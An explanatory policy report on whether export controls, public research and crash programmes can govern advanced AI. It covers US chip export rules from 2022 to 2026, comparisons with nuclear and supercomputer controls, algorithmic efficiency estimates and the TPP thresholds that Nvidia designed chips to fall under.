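# Export controls, public research programmes and crash defensive efforts: which tools for steering dangerous technologies work for advanced AI

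## The three instruments and how they came to be used

Export controls, public research programmes and crash defensive efforts are three tools with which governments try to steer technologies that can do serious harm. Governments used them on a large scale around nuclear weapons and have since tried them on computers, encryption, chemicals, vaccines, software and, most recently, advanced artificial intelligence. Nearly all of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they have civil uses as well as military or otherwise dangerous ones. A nuclear reactor, for example, can make electricity or plutonium. Because a ban would sacrifice the civil benefits, governments have mostly looked for less restrictive measures.

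Denial changes who can build a technology. Governments usually impose it through export controls, laws that require government permission before listed goods, software or knowledge go to a foreign place or person. In the mid-1960s the United States refused to license the sale of a Control Data supercomputer to the French atomic energy commission, which wanted it for work on the hydrogen bomb. France had the money, but American firms made the fastest computers and needed their government's permission to export them.

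Public research changes what gets built by funding valuable work that firms neglect because they can't sell the results. Around 1960, for example, the US Defense Department wanted to be able to tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. No company had a reason to pay for that research, so the department began to fund seismology under a programme named Vela.

Crash defensive efforts aim to make the world better prepared for a danger by the time it arrives. A crash programme is a time-limited effort that spends extra money and accepts waste to reach a fixed goal sooner. For example, Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme of 2020, paid for Covid-19 doses before trials had shown which vaccines worked.

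The three tools depend on one another. Denial rarely keeps a technology from a determined state for ever. More often it lengthens the diffusion lag, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. The value of that extra time depends on how it is used, and a government can use it for research and crash defence, among other things.

### How an export licence works

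American law matters most for AI chips because American firms design the leading ones. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power over dual-use exports, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses that power day to day. The act also covers foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of American content, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

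A seller has four things to work out before shipping, according to a guide from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020).

1. The item. BIS keeps a control list, the official list of items that need a licence, which sorts goods, software and technology by their technical characteristics. Anything under BIS's jurisdiction but not on the list falls into a residual class called EAR99.
2. The destination. The seller compares the item's entry with a chart of countries. An item may need a licence for one country and none for another.
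3. The user. Some buyers need a licence even for goods that would otherwise travel freely. BIS names many of them on its Entity List. It put China's National University of Defense Technology there in 2015 for supporting supercomputing and related nuclear work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).
4. The use. An end-use control is a licence requirement triggered by what an item will be used for or by whom, whatever the item is. Even a low-technology consumer product can need a licence if it supports a prohibited use.

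The seller itself assesses whether it needs a licence. If it concludes that it doesn't, it can ship without any official reviewing the sale. Much of the system therefore depends on what exporters know about their customers and how hard they try to find out.

If the seller does need a licence, it applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose regulations set deadlines for handling applications in *Part 750*. Within 9 days BIS must approve the application, return it, ask for whatever is missing, refer it to other departments or announce that it intends to deny it. The departments of Defense, Energy and State may each review any application. They have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that gives no reasoned recommendation in that time is treated as having no objection.

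When departments disagree over a licence application, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides first. A department that objects has 5 days to appeal to a committee of more senior officials, which decides by majority vote. The case can then go to a review board under the commerce secretary, and finally to the president. The whole process has a 90-day limit, but it can take much longer because BIS does not count days spent waiting for the applicant's answers, checking a buyer abroad through government channels or seeking assurances from a foreign government.

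If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it sends the applicant a letter explaining why, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. An approved licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and often comes with conditions. It is void from the start if the applicant lied, and BIS can revoke it without notice.

The outcome of a licence application depends largely on the review policy that BIS has set in advance for that class of goods. For example, Chinese buyers have always needed a licence for Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, but the likely decision changed in January 2026. Until then, BIS reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers described to the Congressional Research Service as an effective bar. BIS now reviews them case by case, and an applicant must show that the sale will not cut the supply of chips to American customers, that the buyer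 screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product.

### The international regimes

A licence system in one country fails if the buyer can get the same goods from another. Countries therefore created the nonproliferation regime, the set of treaties, supplier agreements and inspections that limits who acquires a weapon or dangerous technology.

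Two of the main agreements are treaties backed by inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in return for help with peaceful nuclear energy. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapon and has its own inspectorate. Neither body can punish violators by itself. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the IAEA supplies information, while the UN Security Council decides on sanctions or force.

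The others are supplier groups: countries that make a controlled item and agree on common export rules.

- CoCom, which ran from 1949 to 1994, coordinated the Western embargo on strategic goods for the Soviet bloc.
- The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's nuclear test of 1974, sets conditions for selling nuclear material and equipment.
- The Australia Group, formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, covers the ingredients and equipment for chemical and, later, biological weapons.
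- The Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987 covers missiles and drones able to carry weapons of mass destruction, along with their parts.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 took over from CoCom and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods.

Each member of these groups writes the common rules into its own law and issues its own licences, and the groups send out no inspectors. In the United States, the items that BIS controls for national security reasons come from Wassenaar's list (Congressional Research Service, 2021). US exporters therefore have to check their products against entries that diplomats negotiated.

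### What goes into advanced AI

*The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, lists three components of AI development: the model, the data and the hardware. For questions of control, it helps to split the work of building the model into algorithms and people, so that the four inputs are algorithms, people, data and hardware.

Chips do the calculation. The important ones are graphics processors and similar designs that carry out enormous numbers of simple operations at once, with fast memory beside them to keep them supplied. Data is the text, code, images and recorded behaviour from which a model learns. Algorithms are the methods for laying out the model and adjusting it, and they spread through published papers, code and researchers' own knowledge. People choose the algorithms and make them work at scale. Chips are physical goods that customs officers can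 inspect, while the other three inputs mostly are not.

Training a model means repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its numbers to improve its outputs. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. Running the model, or inference, means using those fixed numbers to answer a question or carry out a task. Training a leading model occupies a large cluster of chips for a long time. Inference can be spread over many smaller sites, and the total computing power it needs grows with the number of users.

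An export control aimed at training AI models can miss inference, which is the running of trained models. The Congressional Research Service reports that Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China after earlier controls, had fewer processing cores than the H100 it was based on but kept fast memory, which made it well suited to inference. Training and inference have also become harder to separate, because developers now train models partly on the models' own attempts at problems, and producing those attempts is inference.

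The distinction between owning chips and renting them matters just as much. A company can buy chips, or it can pay to use chips remotely in someone else's data centre. Traditional export controls apply when an item crosses a border, but a rented chip stays in the data centre. The National Law Review (2026) recounts that for several years the law barred Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips but seemed to let them rent the same chips abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips in those years.

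### US chip controls from October 2022 to November 2026

Before 2022, Washington mostly restricted exports to named Chinese firms, such as the telecoms company Huawei. In October 2022 it began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to all of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS updated public information page on export controls imposed on advanced computing* (2022) describes the early rules, and the Congressional Research Service lists those up to September 2025. The bureau's *News and Updates* carries the later notices, which refer to AI as "super intelligence".

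| Date | Step | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | Hold back China's advanced computing and its ability to make such chips |
| 17 October 2023 | New technical limits and wider country coverage | Catch chips redesigned to fall just under the 2022 limits; stop resale through third countries |
| 2 December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Deny the memory that AI chips need |
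| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing of chips and some model weights | Close off computing power reached through third countries |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Bring a chip made for the Chinese market under control |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS drops the Diffusion Rule before companies have to comply | Spare American firms new burdens and repair relations with countries in its second tier |
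| August 2025 | Approval of H20 sales to China | Reopen the market for a weaker chip, with 15% of proceeds for the US government |
| 29 August 2025 | End of licence-free equipment exports to foreign-owned chip factories in China | Keep those factories running without letting them expand or upgrade |
| 29 September 2025 | Affiliates Rule: restrictions extend to firms at least half owned by listed ones | Stop listed firms from buying through subsidiaries |
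| 13 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Allow sales to approved Chinese customers |
| 10 July 2026 | Licence-free advanced chips for the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies | Support a defence partner that has promised investment |
| 16 November 2026 | Rule on remote access | Stop Chinese companies from renting abroad what they may not buy |

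The steps up to the end of 2024 follow a clear order. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as moving up the supply chain, from chips to the tools for making them and then to the components of those tools. From 2025 the direction is mixed, with BIS tightening some rules and loosening others within weeks. BIS also gave a wider range of reasons. When it opened the way for sales of the H200, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is a commercial aim as much as a security one.

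The controls also became part of trade diplomacy. According to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026), BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year soon after adopting it, then in November 2026 extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, the date to which Washington and Beijing had prolonged their trade truce. Whether the chip controls worked depends on which of these purposes is being judged, and in which year.

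### What it means for an instrument to transfer

An instrument transfers to AI if it works there for the same reason it worked in the old field. Resemblance between the two technologies is not enough, because both may be dual-use and frightening when only one has the feature that made the instrument effective.

Wasil and colleagues compared five international security arrangements, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none. The Soviet Union was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention but ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The researchers conclude from such cases that any international agreement on AI will probably need effective verification as its foundation.

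The conclusion is reasonable, but their own cases complicate it. Iran's hidden nuclear work came to light in 2002 because an Iranian opposition group revealed it. IAEA inspectors then confirmed the tip and found violations. They could do so because nuclear facilities are large and fixed in place, so inspectors who know where to look have something to examine. Inspection might therefore work for data centres, which are also large and fixed in place, but fail for model weights, which can be copied as files.

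An instrument's past failures can also recur in AI if their cause is still present. An instrument may also succeed in AI for a new reason, in which case its older record is not evidence either way. Paying early for vaccine doses saved time because manufacturers would otherwise have waited for trial results before producing at scale. The same spending would achieve much less where a defence is late for another reason, for example because nobody has worked out how to build it or because its users are slow to install it.

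## Deciding whether a technology has anything that can be controlled

A government that wants to deny others a technology first has to find something it can withhold. The best candidate is a chokepoint, an input that is hard to replace and has few enough suppliers that they can keep it from others. Nuclear nonproliferation relies on controlling fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Six questions help decide whether advanced AI chips could be a similar chokepoint.

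| Question | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an input nobody can do without? | Yes, for every bomb | Yes for training a leading model; only a few chips for running one |
| How few make it? | A small number of states | A handful of companies |
| Can it be counted or detected? | Yes: inspectors can weigh it and measure its radiation | Large data centres are conspicuous; loose chips are easy to hide |
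| How long does it last once acquired? | Thousands of years or more | Some years |
| How large is honest civil demand? | Small for bomb-grade material | Enormous |
| How fast does the amount needed fall? | Hardly: about 6 kg of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb, perhaps 4 kg in a modern one | About sixfold a year for a fixed capability, with wide uncertainty |

A country can know how a nuclear bomb works and still be unable to build one, because enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from spent fuel takes industrial facilities. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that AI has a similar dependence, since nobody can train an advanced model without advanced chips. But this dependence weakens sharply once training ends. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Copying a trained model also costs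 almost nothing, while each additional bomb needs more enriched uranium or plutonium.

Chips are also harder to detect than nuclear materials and equipment. Reactors, fuel and centrifuges are difficult to move across a border unnoticed, as Klyman and Piliero point out, while chips travel in ordinary freight. Big AI data centres are easier to find, and Barnett suggests looking for them with satellite images, power records and supply-chain paperwork. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few such sites. But if the world had ten million advanced chips and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the missing 100,000 could be enough to train a leading model.

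The short useful life of AI chips makes them easier to control than plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a state that evades the controls once can keep its material indefinitely. AI chips wear out and are outperformed by newer ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. A country that wants to stay near the frontier therefore has to keep buying chips, which gives suppliers repeated chances to refuse.

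Civil demand makes a technology harder to control. Ordinary power reactors run on uranium far below bomb grade, so a supplier can help a country generate electricity without selling it material for a bomb. Klyman and Piliero write that enrichment to bomb grade and reprocessing have no peaceful purpose, but some research reactors burn highly enriched uranium and France reuses reprocessed plutonium in its power stations. Still, the line between civil and military use is much clearer for nuclear technology than for AI. The same model, running on the same chips, can help a chemist design a medicine or a nerve agent, so almost every refusal to sell chips risks turning away a legitimate customer.

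### Why so few companies can make AI chips

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, owns no chip factories. It uses software to lay out a chip's billions of transistors, then sends the design to a manufacturer, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

TSMC builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch the pattern or deposit new material. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths, so the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and focus it with mirrors. TSMC buys these machines from a single company, ASML, in the Netherlands. Only a few firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with the finished chips.

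Few companies work at each stage of the chain because each stage takes long practice and very large investment. A manufacturer learns to reduce defects by producing at volume, and it needs many customers to pay for a factory. A newcomer has neither the experience nor the customers. A determined government can cover the newcomer's losses but can't quickly provide the experience. Barnett notes that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature.

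This gives governments more than one place to intervene. Blocking chip exports has a quick effect, but officials have to stop a great many small objects. A ban on lithography machines works more slowly but is much easier to police, because the machines are enormous, few in number and dependent on the maker's engineers and spare parts. Barnett also thinks it is easier to track new chip production than to find chips already sold, and recommends controls on manufacturing equipment to keep the supply chain concentrated. No one country owns the whole chain, though, so the United States can't cut off access alone.

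### The case against the nuclear model

The defence researchers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the comparison with nuclear weapons misleads governments. Their argument has three premises.

AI has a wider range of uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI is useful in most parts of the economy, and its most common uses are likely to be commercial. This is a strong argument against licensing all AI, but a weaker one against a narrower rule, because an export control can cover the chips that fill large data centres and leave out those in phones and laptops. Even a narrow rule is costly, though, because many customers of large data centres are ordinary businesses.

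The premise that matters most for export controls is that AI has no "excludable" input, one that suppliers can reliably keep from others. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders can't get without them. They doubt that chips meet this condition. Smugglers have taken Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better algorithms can partly replace better chips.

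All of this shows that the barrier leaks, but chips still look like a real chokepoint. How much a leak matters depends on what the buyer wants to do. A few hundred smuggled chips can run a model for many people, but on Barnett's figures they fall far short of what it takes to train a leading one. Klyman and Piliero, who are also sceptical of the nuclear analogy, accept that governments can control computing power. Four years after the first American controls, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* still described China as short of chips.

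Horowitz and Kahn argue that the value of AI varies continuously with how well it performs. A state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even a crude weapon changes how other states treat it, whereas AI is more like the combustion engine. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might be an exception.

This last premise, that value rises continuously with quality, supports chip controls better than Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge. If it is right, even incomplete controls are worth something when they keep a rival a few months behind, whereas a regime that lets through one bomb's worth of plutonium has failed if one crude bomb is enough. But the premise also implies that weaker models are useful. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that openly available models a little behind the best may suffice for most business, criminal and core military purposes. If so, withholding the best chips would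 not prevent many important uses.

The disagreement over export controls is smaller than Horowitz and Kahn's title implies. They accept that controls give a country time before its competitors catch up. They object to the hope of locking the technology down, and would rather put effort into standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which manage technologies that many countries already have.

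### What four earlier technologies suggest

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer asks whether each technology posed security or safety risks, was dual-use, took great resources to develop, and involved physical assets that someone could control. Only nuclear technology clearly meets all four criteria. Encryption posed risks and had military uses, but it took few resources to develop and consisted mostly of knowledge and software. American export controls failed to keep it from motivated users.

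Encryption therefore supports Horowitz and Kahn's claim that denial needs a physical input. The other cases count against a simple version of the reply to that claim. Vermeer also finds controllable physical assets in the Internet and genetic engineering, yet neither came under a denial regime like the nuclear one. The US government paid for the early Internet, then deliberately handed its development to private bodies. In genetic engineering, scientists paused certain experiments in the 1970s until they could agree on safety rules, and laboratories everywhere complied. Agreement on editing human embryos was weaker. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited in breach of his country's regulations, using no scarce ingredient that a supplier could have refused him.

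A physical input seems to help a government control a technology only while the technology is also expensive to enter. This fits Vermeer's conclusion that elements of nuclear governance may suit AI if it is dangerous, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on assets that authorities can monitor. He warns against repeating the experience with encryption if AI becomes dangerous and cheap. Four cases can't establish a rule, especially as he picked them mainly because influential people were already citing them as models. But they are a reason to watch the cost of entry, which in AI depends heavily on how much computation a given capability takes.

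### How better algorithms wear the controls down

Algorithmic progress is a fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed capability, and it has been under way since at least 2012. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, which means the requirement fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

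For recent language models the pace appears to be much faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then related each model's capability, C, to the number of operations in its training, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k uses three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. If C stays fixed, a year's rise in b allows F to fall by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

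At that rate, a capability that needs 36 units of computing today will need 6 next year and 1 the year after. If cheaper hardware also lets a dollar buy 1.3 times as much computing each year, the cost of training a model to that capability falls nearly eightfold a year, for example from $61 million today to about $1 million in two years.

How long a control on training can last depends on the smallest cluster of chips that inspectors can reliably find. If training takes N chips today, inspectors overlook clusters smaller than m, and the number of chips needed falls by a factor r each year, the control lasts ln(N/m) / ln(r) years, assuming the same type of chip and the same length of training. If N is 100,000, Barnett's upper figure, and inspectors miss clusters of fewer than 100 chips, a sixfold annual fall gives 3.9 years. He cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold, which would give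 6.3 and 1.7 years respectively.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates from the three Llama families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. They also assumed that better algorithms help equally at every scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many innovations do little for small training runs but a lot for large ones. If so, small hidden clusters will catch up more slowly than the calculation implies.

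Other evidence suggests that the past rate may be too low. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the capabilities of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR judged that most of the speedup probably came from AI now doing part of the research. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

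In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). According to his internal figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, relays an example from OpenAI, whose models GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, can raise capability without changing the text-prediction measure.

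Chips still matter because developers need them to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. In that model, a laboratory that loses half its research computing but keeps all its staff slows to about 73% of its former pace. Chip controls can therefore slow a rival's own discoveries, but the rival can still read about discoveries made elsewhere.

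Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to preserve the option of restraining AI. He rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and losing track of chips as difficult to reverse, but thinks governments can recover from a breach in the monitoring of known data centres. He recommends acting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. This argument is persuasive for cheap precautions such as counting chips. It is less useful for expensive ones, because a government that doesn't know when it will lose the ability to restrain AI can't judge how much another year of control is worth.

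### Holding back a rival and containing an old capability

Falling requirements don't automatically help a rival catch the leaders, because the leaders use the better algorithms too. The formula from Ho and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the lead that extra chips provide. A developer with ten times a rival's computing power and the same algorithms is ahead by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units of capability. Leading models have gained about 0.55 units a year, so the lead is about eight months. With the estimates of k from the separate Llama families, it would be six to ten months. The lead persists as algorithms improve if both sides get the improvements and the ratio of their chips stays the same.

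A tenfold advantage yields a lead of only eight months, but that is comparable to the actual gap. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. A state that fears a rival's most advanced military or research systems may think a lead of that size is worth having.

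Preventing an existing capability from spreading is much harder, because the cost of reaching the same level of capability keeps falling. A criminal group needs only a model good enough to break into a hospital's network, not the best in the world. Chip controls can delay such a group from training one, perhaps by a few years. But if a developer publishes the weights of a suitable model, the group doesn't have to train its own. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, and so fit on a portable drive.

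The nuclear method of withholding a physical input can also work for very large AI training runs. Chips, like fissile material, are scarce because few can make them and newcomers take years to learn how. The method cannot contain capabilities that already exist. A government that adopts chip controls should expect them to hold a rival back by months and delay wider spread by a few years at most. Controls on chipmaking machines deserve priority over controls on chips, because better algorithms don't help a country build a lithography machine unless AI itself speeds up the engineering.

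## Writing the control list and setting its thresholds

Once a government has found a chokepoint, it has to describe it precisely enough for exporters to know which products need a licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps two lists. Its trigger list covers equipment with little use outside nuclear work, and is so named because exporting such equipment triggers international inspections in the buyer's country. One entry covers power supplies "especially designed or prepared" for the motors of uranium centrifuges. This wording inconveniences few honest traders, but a buyer can get round it by ordering a general-purpose power supply.

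The Nuclear Suppliers Group added a dual-use list in 1992, after inspectors discovered how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its secret bomb programme. Because the list applies whatever the maker intended, it needs technical limits. For example, it covers any power supply that delivers at least 40 volt-amperes, runs at 600 hertz or more and holds its frequency to within 0.2%, even though some ordinary factories need one too.

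Governments fill the remaining gaps in the list with catch-all clauses, which are end-use controls that require a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows they will serve a prohibited purpose. Since October 2022, for example, BIS has required licences for many otherwise unrestricted parts bound for Chinese supercomputers. It defines a supercomputer as a system that performs at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or twice as many 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet.

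Broad wording catches more evasion but leaves exporters unsure what is legal. Companies raised this problem after the first AI chip controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records the agency's replies. One company objected that a whole computer needed a licence if it contained a single listed chip. BIS kept that provision because sellers could otherwise evade the control by building chips into larger products. There were also objections to a clause covering anything elsewhere on the list that matched the chips' performance, and BIS replaced it with nine named entries. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill to write chip limits into law, again uses broad wording and includes products "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to listed ones.

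### Drawing a line through a continuum

No natural cutoff separates dangerous missiles from the rest, so members of the Missile Technology Control Regime had to choose one. They agreed to presume against exporting any rocket or drone able to carry 500 kg for 300 km. They took 500 kg as the weight of a fairly crude nuclear warhead and 300 km as a strategic distance in the world's most compact conflict zones. A missile that carries 490 kg for 290 km falls below the threshold but is hardly less dangerous. Officials also have to consider whether a missile sold with a heavy warhead could fly further with a lighter one.

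Sellers design products to stay just under such thresholds. Russia belonged to the regime when it developed the BrahMos cruise missile with India, then a non-member, and the partners gave it a range of 290 km. They extended the range after India joined in 2016. Governments also reinterpret the thresholds. In 2020 the United States began treating large drones slower than 800 km/h as less sensitive, although their range and payload had not changed.

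Nuclear technology had no ready-made boundary either. Most proliferation crises centred on disagreement about where peaceful use ended, as the historian Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, and the rules that survived were those that states would accept. Officials can therefore still set a threshold for AI. Because no natural one exists, they should be able to explain why they chose a particular number and be ready to change it.

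### The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

American controls on supercomputers are the closest precedent for limits on AI chips. Officials feared that fast machines would help other states design weapons, and they scored each computer in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, describes how the system developed.

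In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while those in Iran, Iraq and Libya could get almost nothing. The third tier held 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but military buyers needed a licence for computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more.

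The civilian limit for the third tier reached 20,000 MTOPS in early 2000 and 28,000 that August, when the government dropped the separate military limit. In January 2002 the president raised it from 85,000 to 190,000, according to GAO's *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002). The limit had grown 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

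Officials set these thresholds by looking at what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 they expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the threshold at 28,000. They based the 2002 increase mainly on the expected arrival of systems with 32 Intel Itanium processors, as IT World Canada reported.

A 1997 law required the president to justify each change to the limit by considering whether other countries sold the affected computers, what military uses they had and how those uses would affect American security. GAO found that the August 2000 justification covered only 22 of 172 known military uses for computers up to the new limit. Of the 172, 47 had run on machines between the old limit and the new one, but the justification did not assess the consequences of Russia or China using such machines for the same purposes.

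Clusters then undermined the whole approach. A cluster joins many ordinary computers through a network and divides a problem among them. In 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so the scores of eight of them added up to the new limit. Engineers had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy. A research centre in India had a cluster, and an Indian facility on the Entity List was advertising its own design. Raising the limit to 70,000 would not have solved the problem, because buyers could add more machines.

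The MTOPS score was also misleading. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast data moved between processor, memory and other machines. The actual performance of delivered systems differed from their calculated performance by as much as a factor of two. By 2006 the government had replaced MTOPS with Weighted TeraFLOPS, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

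The controls initially had some use. In 1998 GAO's *Export Controls* concluded that third-tier countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sellers, and American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors there. Even in 2000, officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory said that a cluster was easier to build than to operate, because its owners had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer vendor's software did automatically.

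AI developers routinely link chips into clusters, so a limit on single chips has the same weakness as a limit on single computers. But the clusters of 2000 used processors that factories made for the general public by the tens of thousands a month, while the best AI clusters use data-centre chips, which are scarce and export-controlled. A chip limit would fail in the same way only if chips below the threshold were good enough and plentiful enough to replace those above it.

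### How to score an AI chip

The main measure today is total processing performance, or TPP, the computing power of a chip adjusted for the length of the numbers it handles. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × (multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions) × (bits per number)

The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia lists the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a figure that already counts both, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The calculation for 16-bit numbers gives almost the same result, because the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. If the results for different bit lengths differ, the chip's TPP is the highest one.

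The performance figure must be for dense data. Some chips can skip zeros in suitably arranged data, which doubles their advertised speed. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) says the H200 has 13 times the computing performance of the H20, because it compares the H200's speed on data with zeros to the H20's speed on dense data. The ratio is 6.7 when both speeds are for dense data.

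In October 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 and had a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, the leading chip of 2020, scored 4,992 and had a connection of exactly 600. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical to the A100 and H100 but had connections of 400 gigabytes a second. A slower connection makes it harder to train a model across many chips, but good engineers can reduce the loss. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s by reorganising how the chips shared the work.

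BIS dropped connection speed as a criterion in October 2023, so that a slower link could no longer exempt a powerful chip. Buyers could still have combined many smaller chips, as a summary by lawyers on Mondaq (2023) explains, so BIS added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

If a manufacturer cut the H100's design into four equal chips, each would score about 3,960, which is below 4,800, and the four together would match the original. But each would have the same density as the H100, which is 19.4 (its score divided by its area of 814 square millimetres). To lower the density, the manufacturer would have to spread the computing over more silicon, which costs money.

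Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip comes under control if it meets any of these conditions:

- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2

### Chips built to fit the rules

Nvidia then designed three more chips for China. The table gives scores calculated from its published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed, GB/s | Position |
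|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Just over the 2022 limits |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Under the 2022 link limit; under control from 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Far over the limits |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | Under the 2022 link limit; under control from 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Just under 2,400, and under the 3.2 density limit |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | 64 | Just under the 3.2 density limit |
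| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | 64 | Just under 1,600 |

The H20 showed that the measure leaves out memory speed. The chip's score is less than a sixth of the H100's, but its memory is faster, at 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350. Memory speed matters because a language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and the chip has to read the model's weights for each one.

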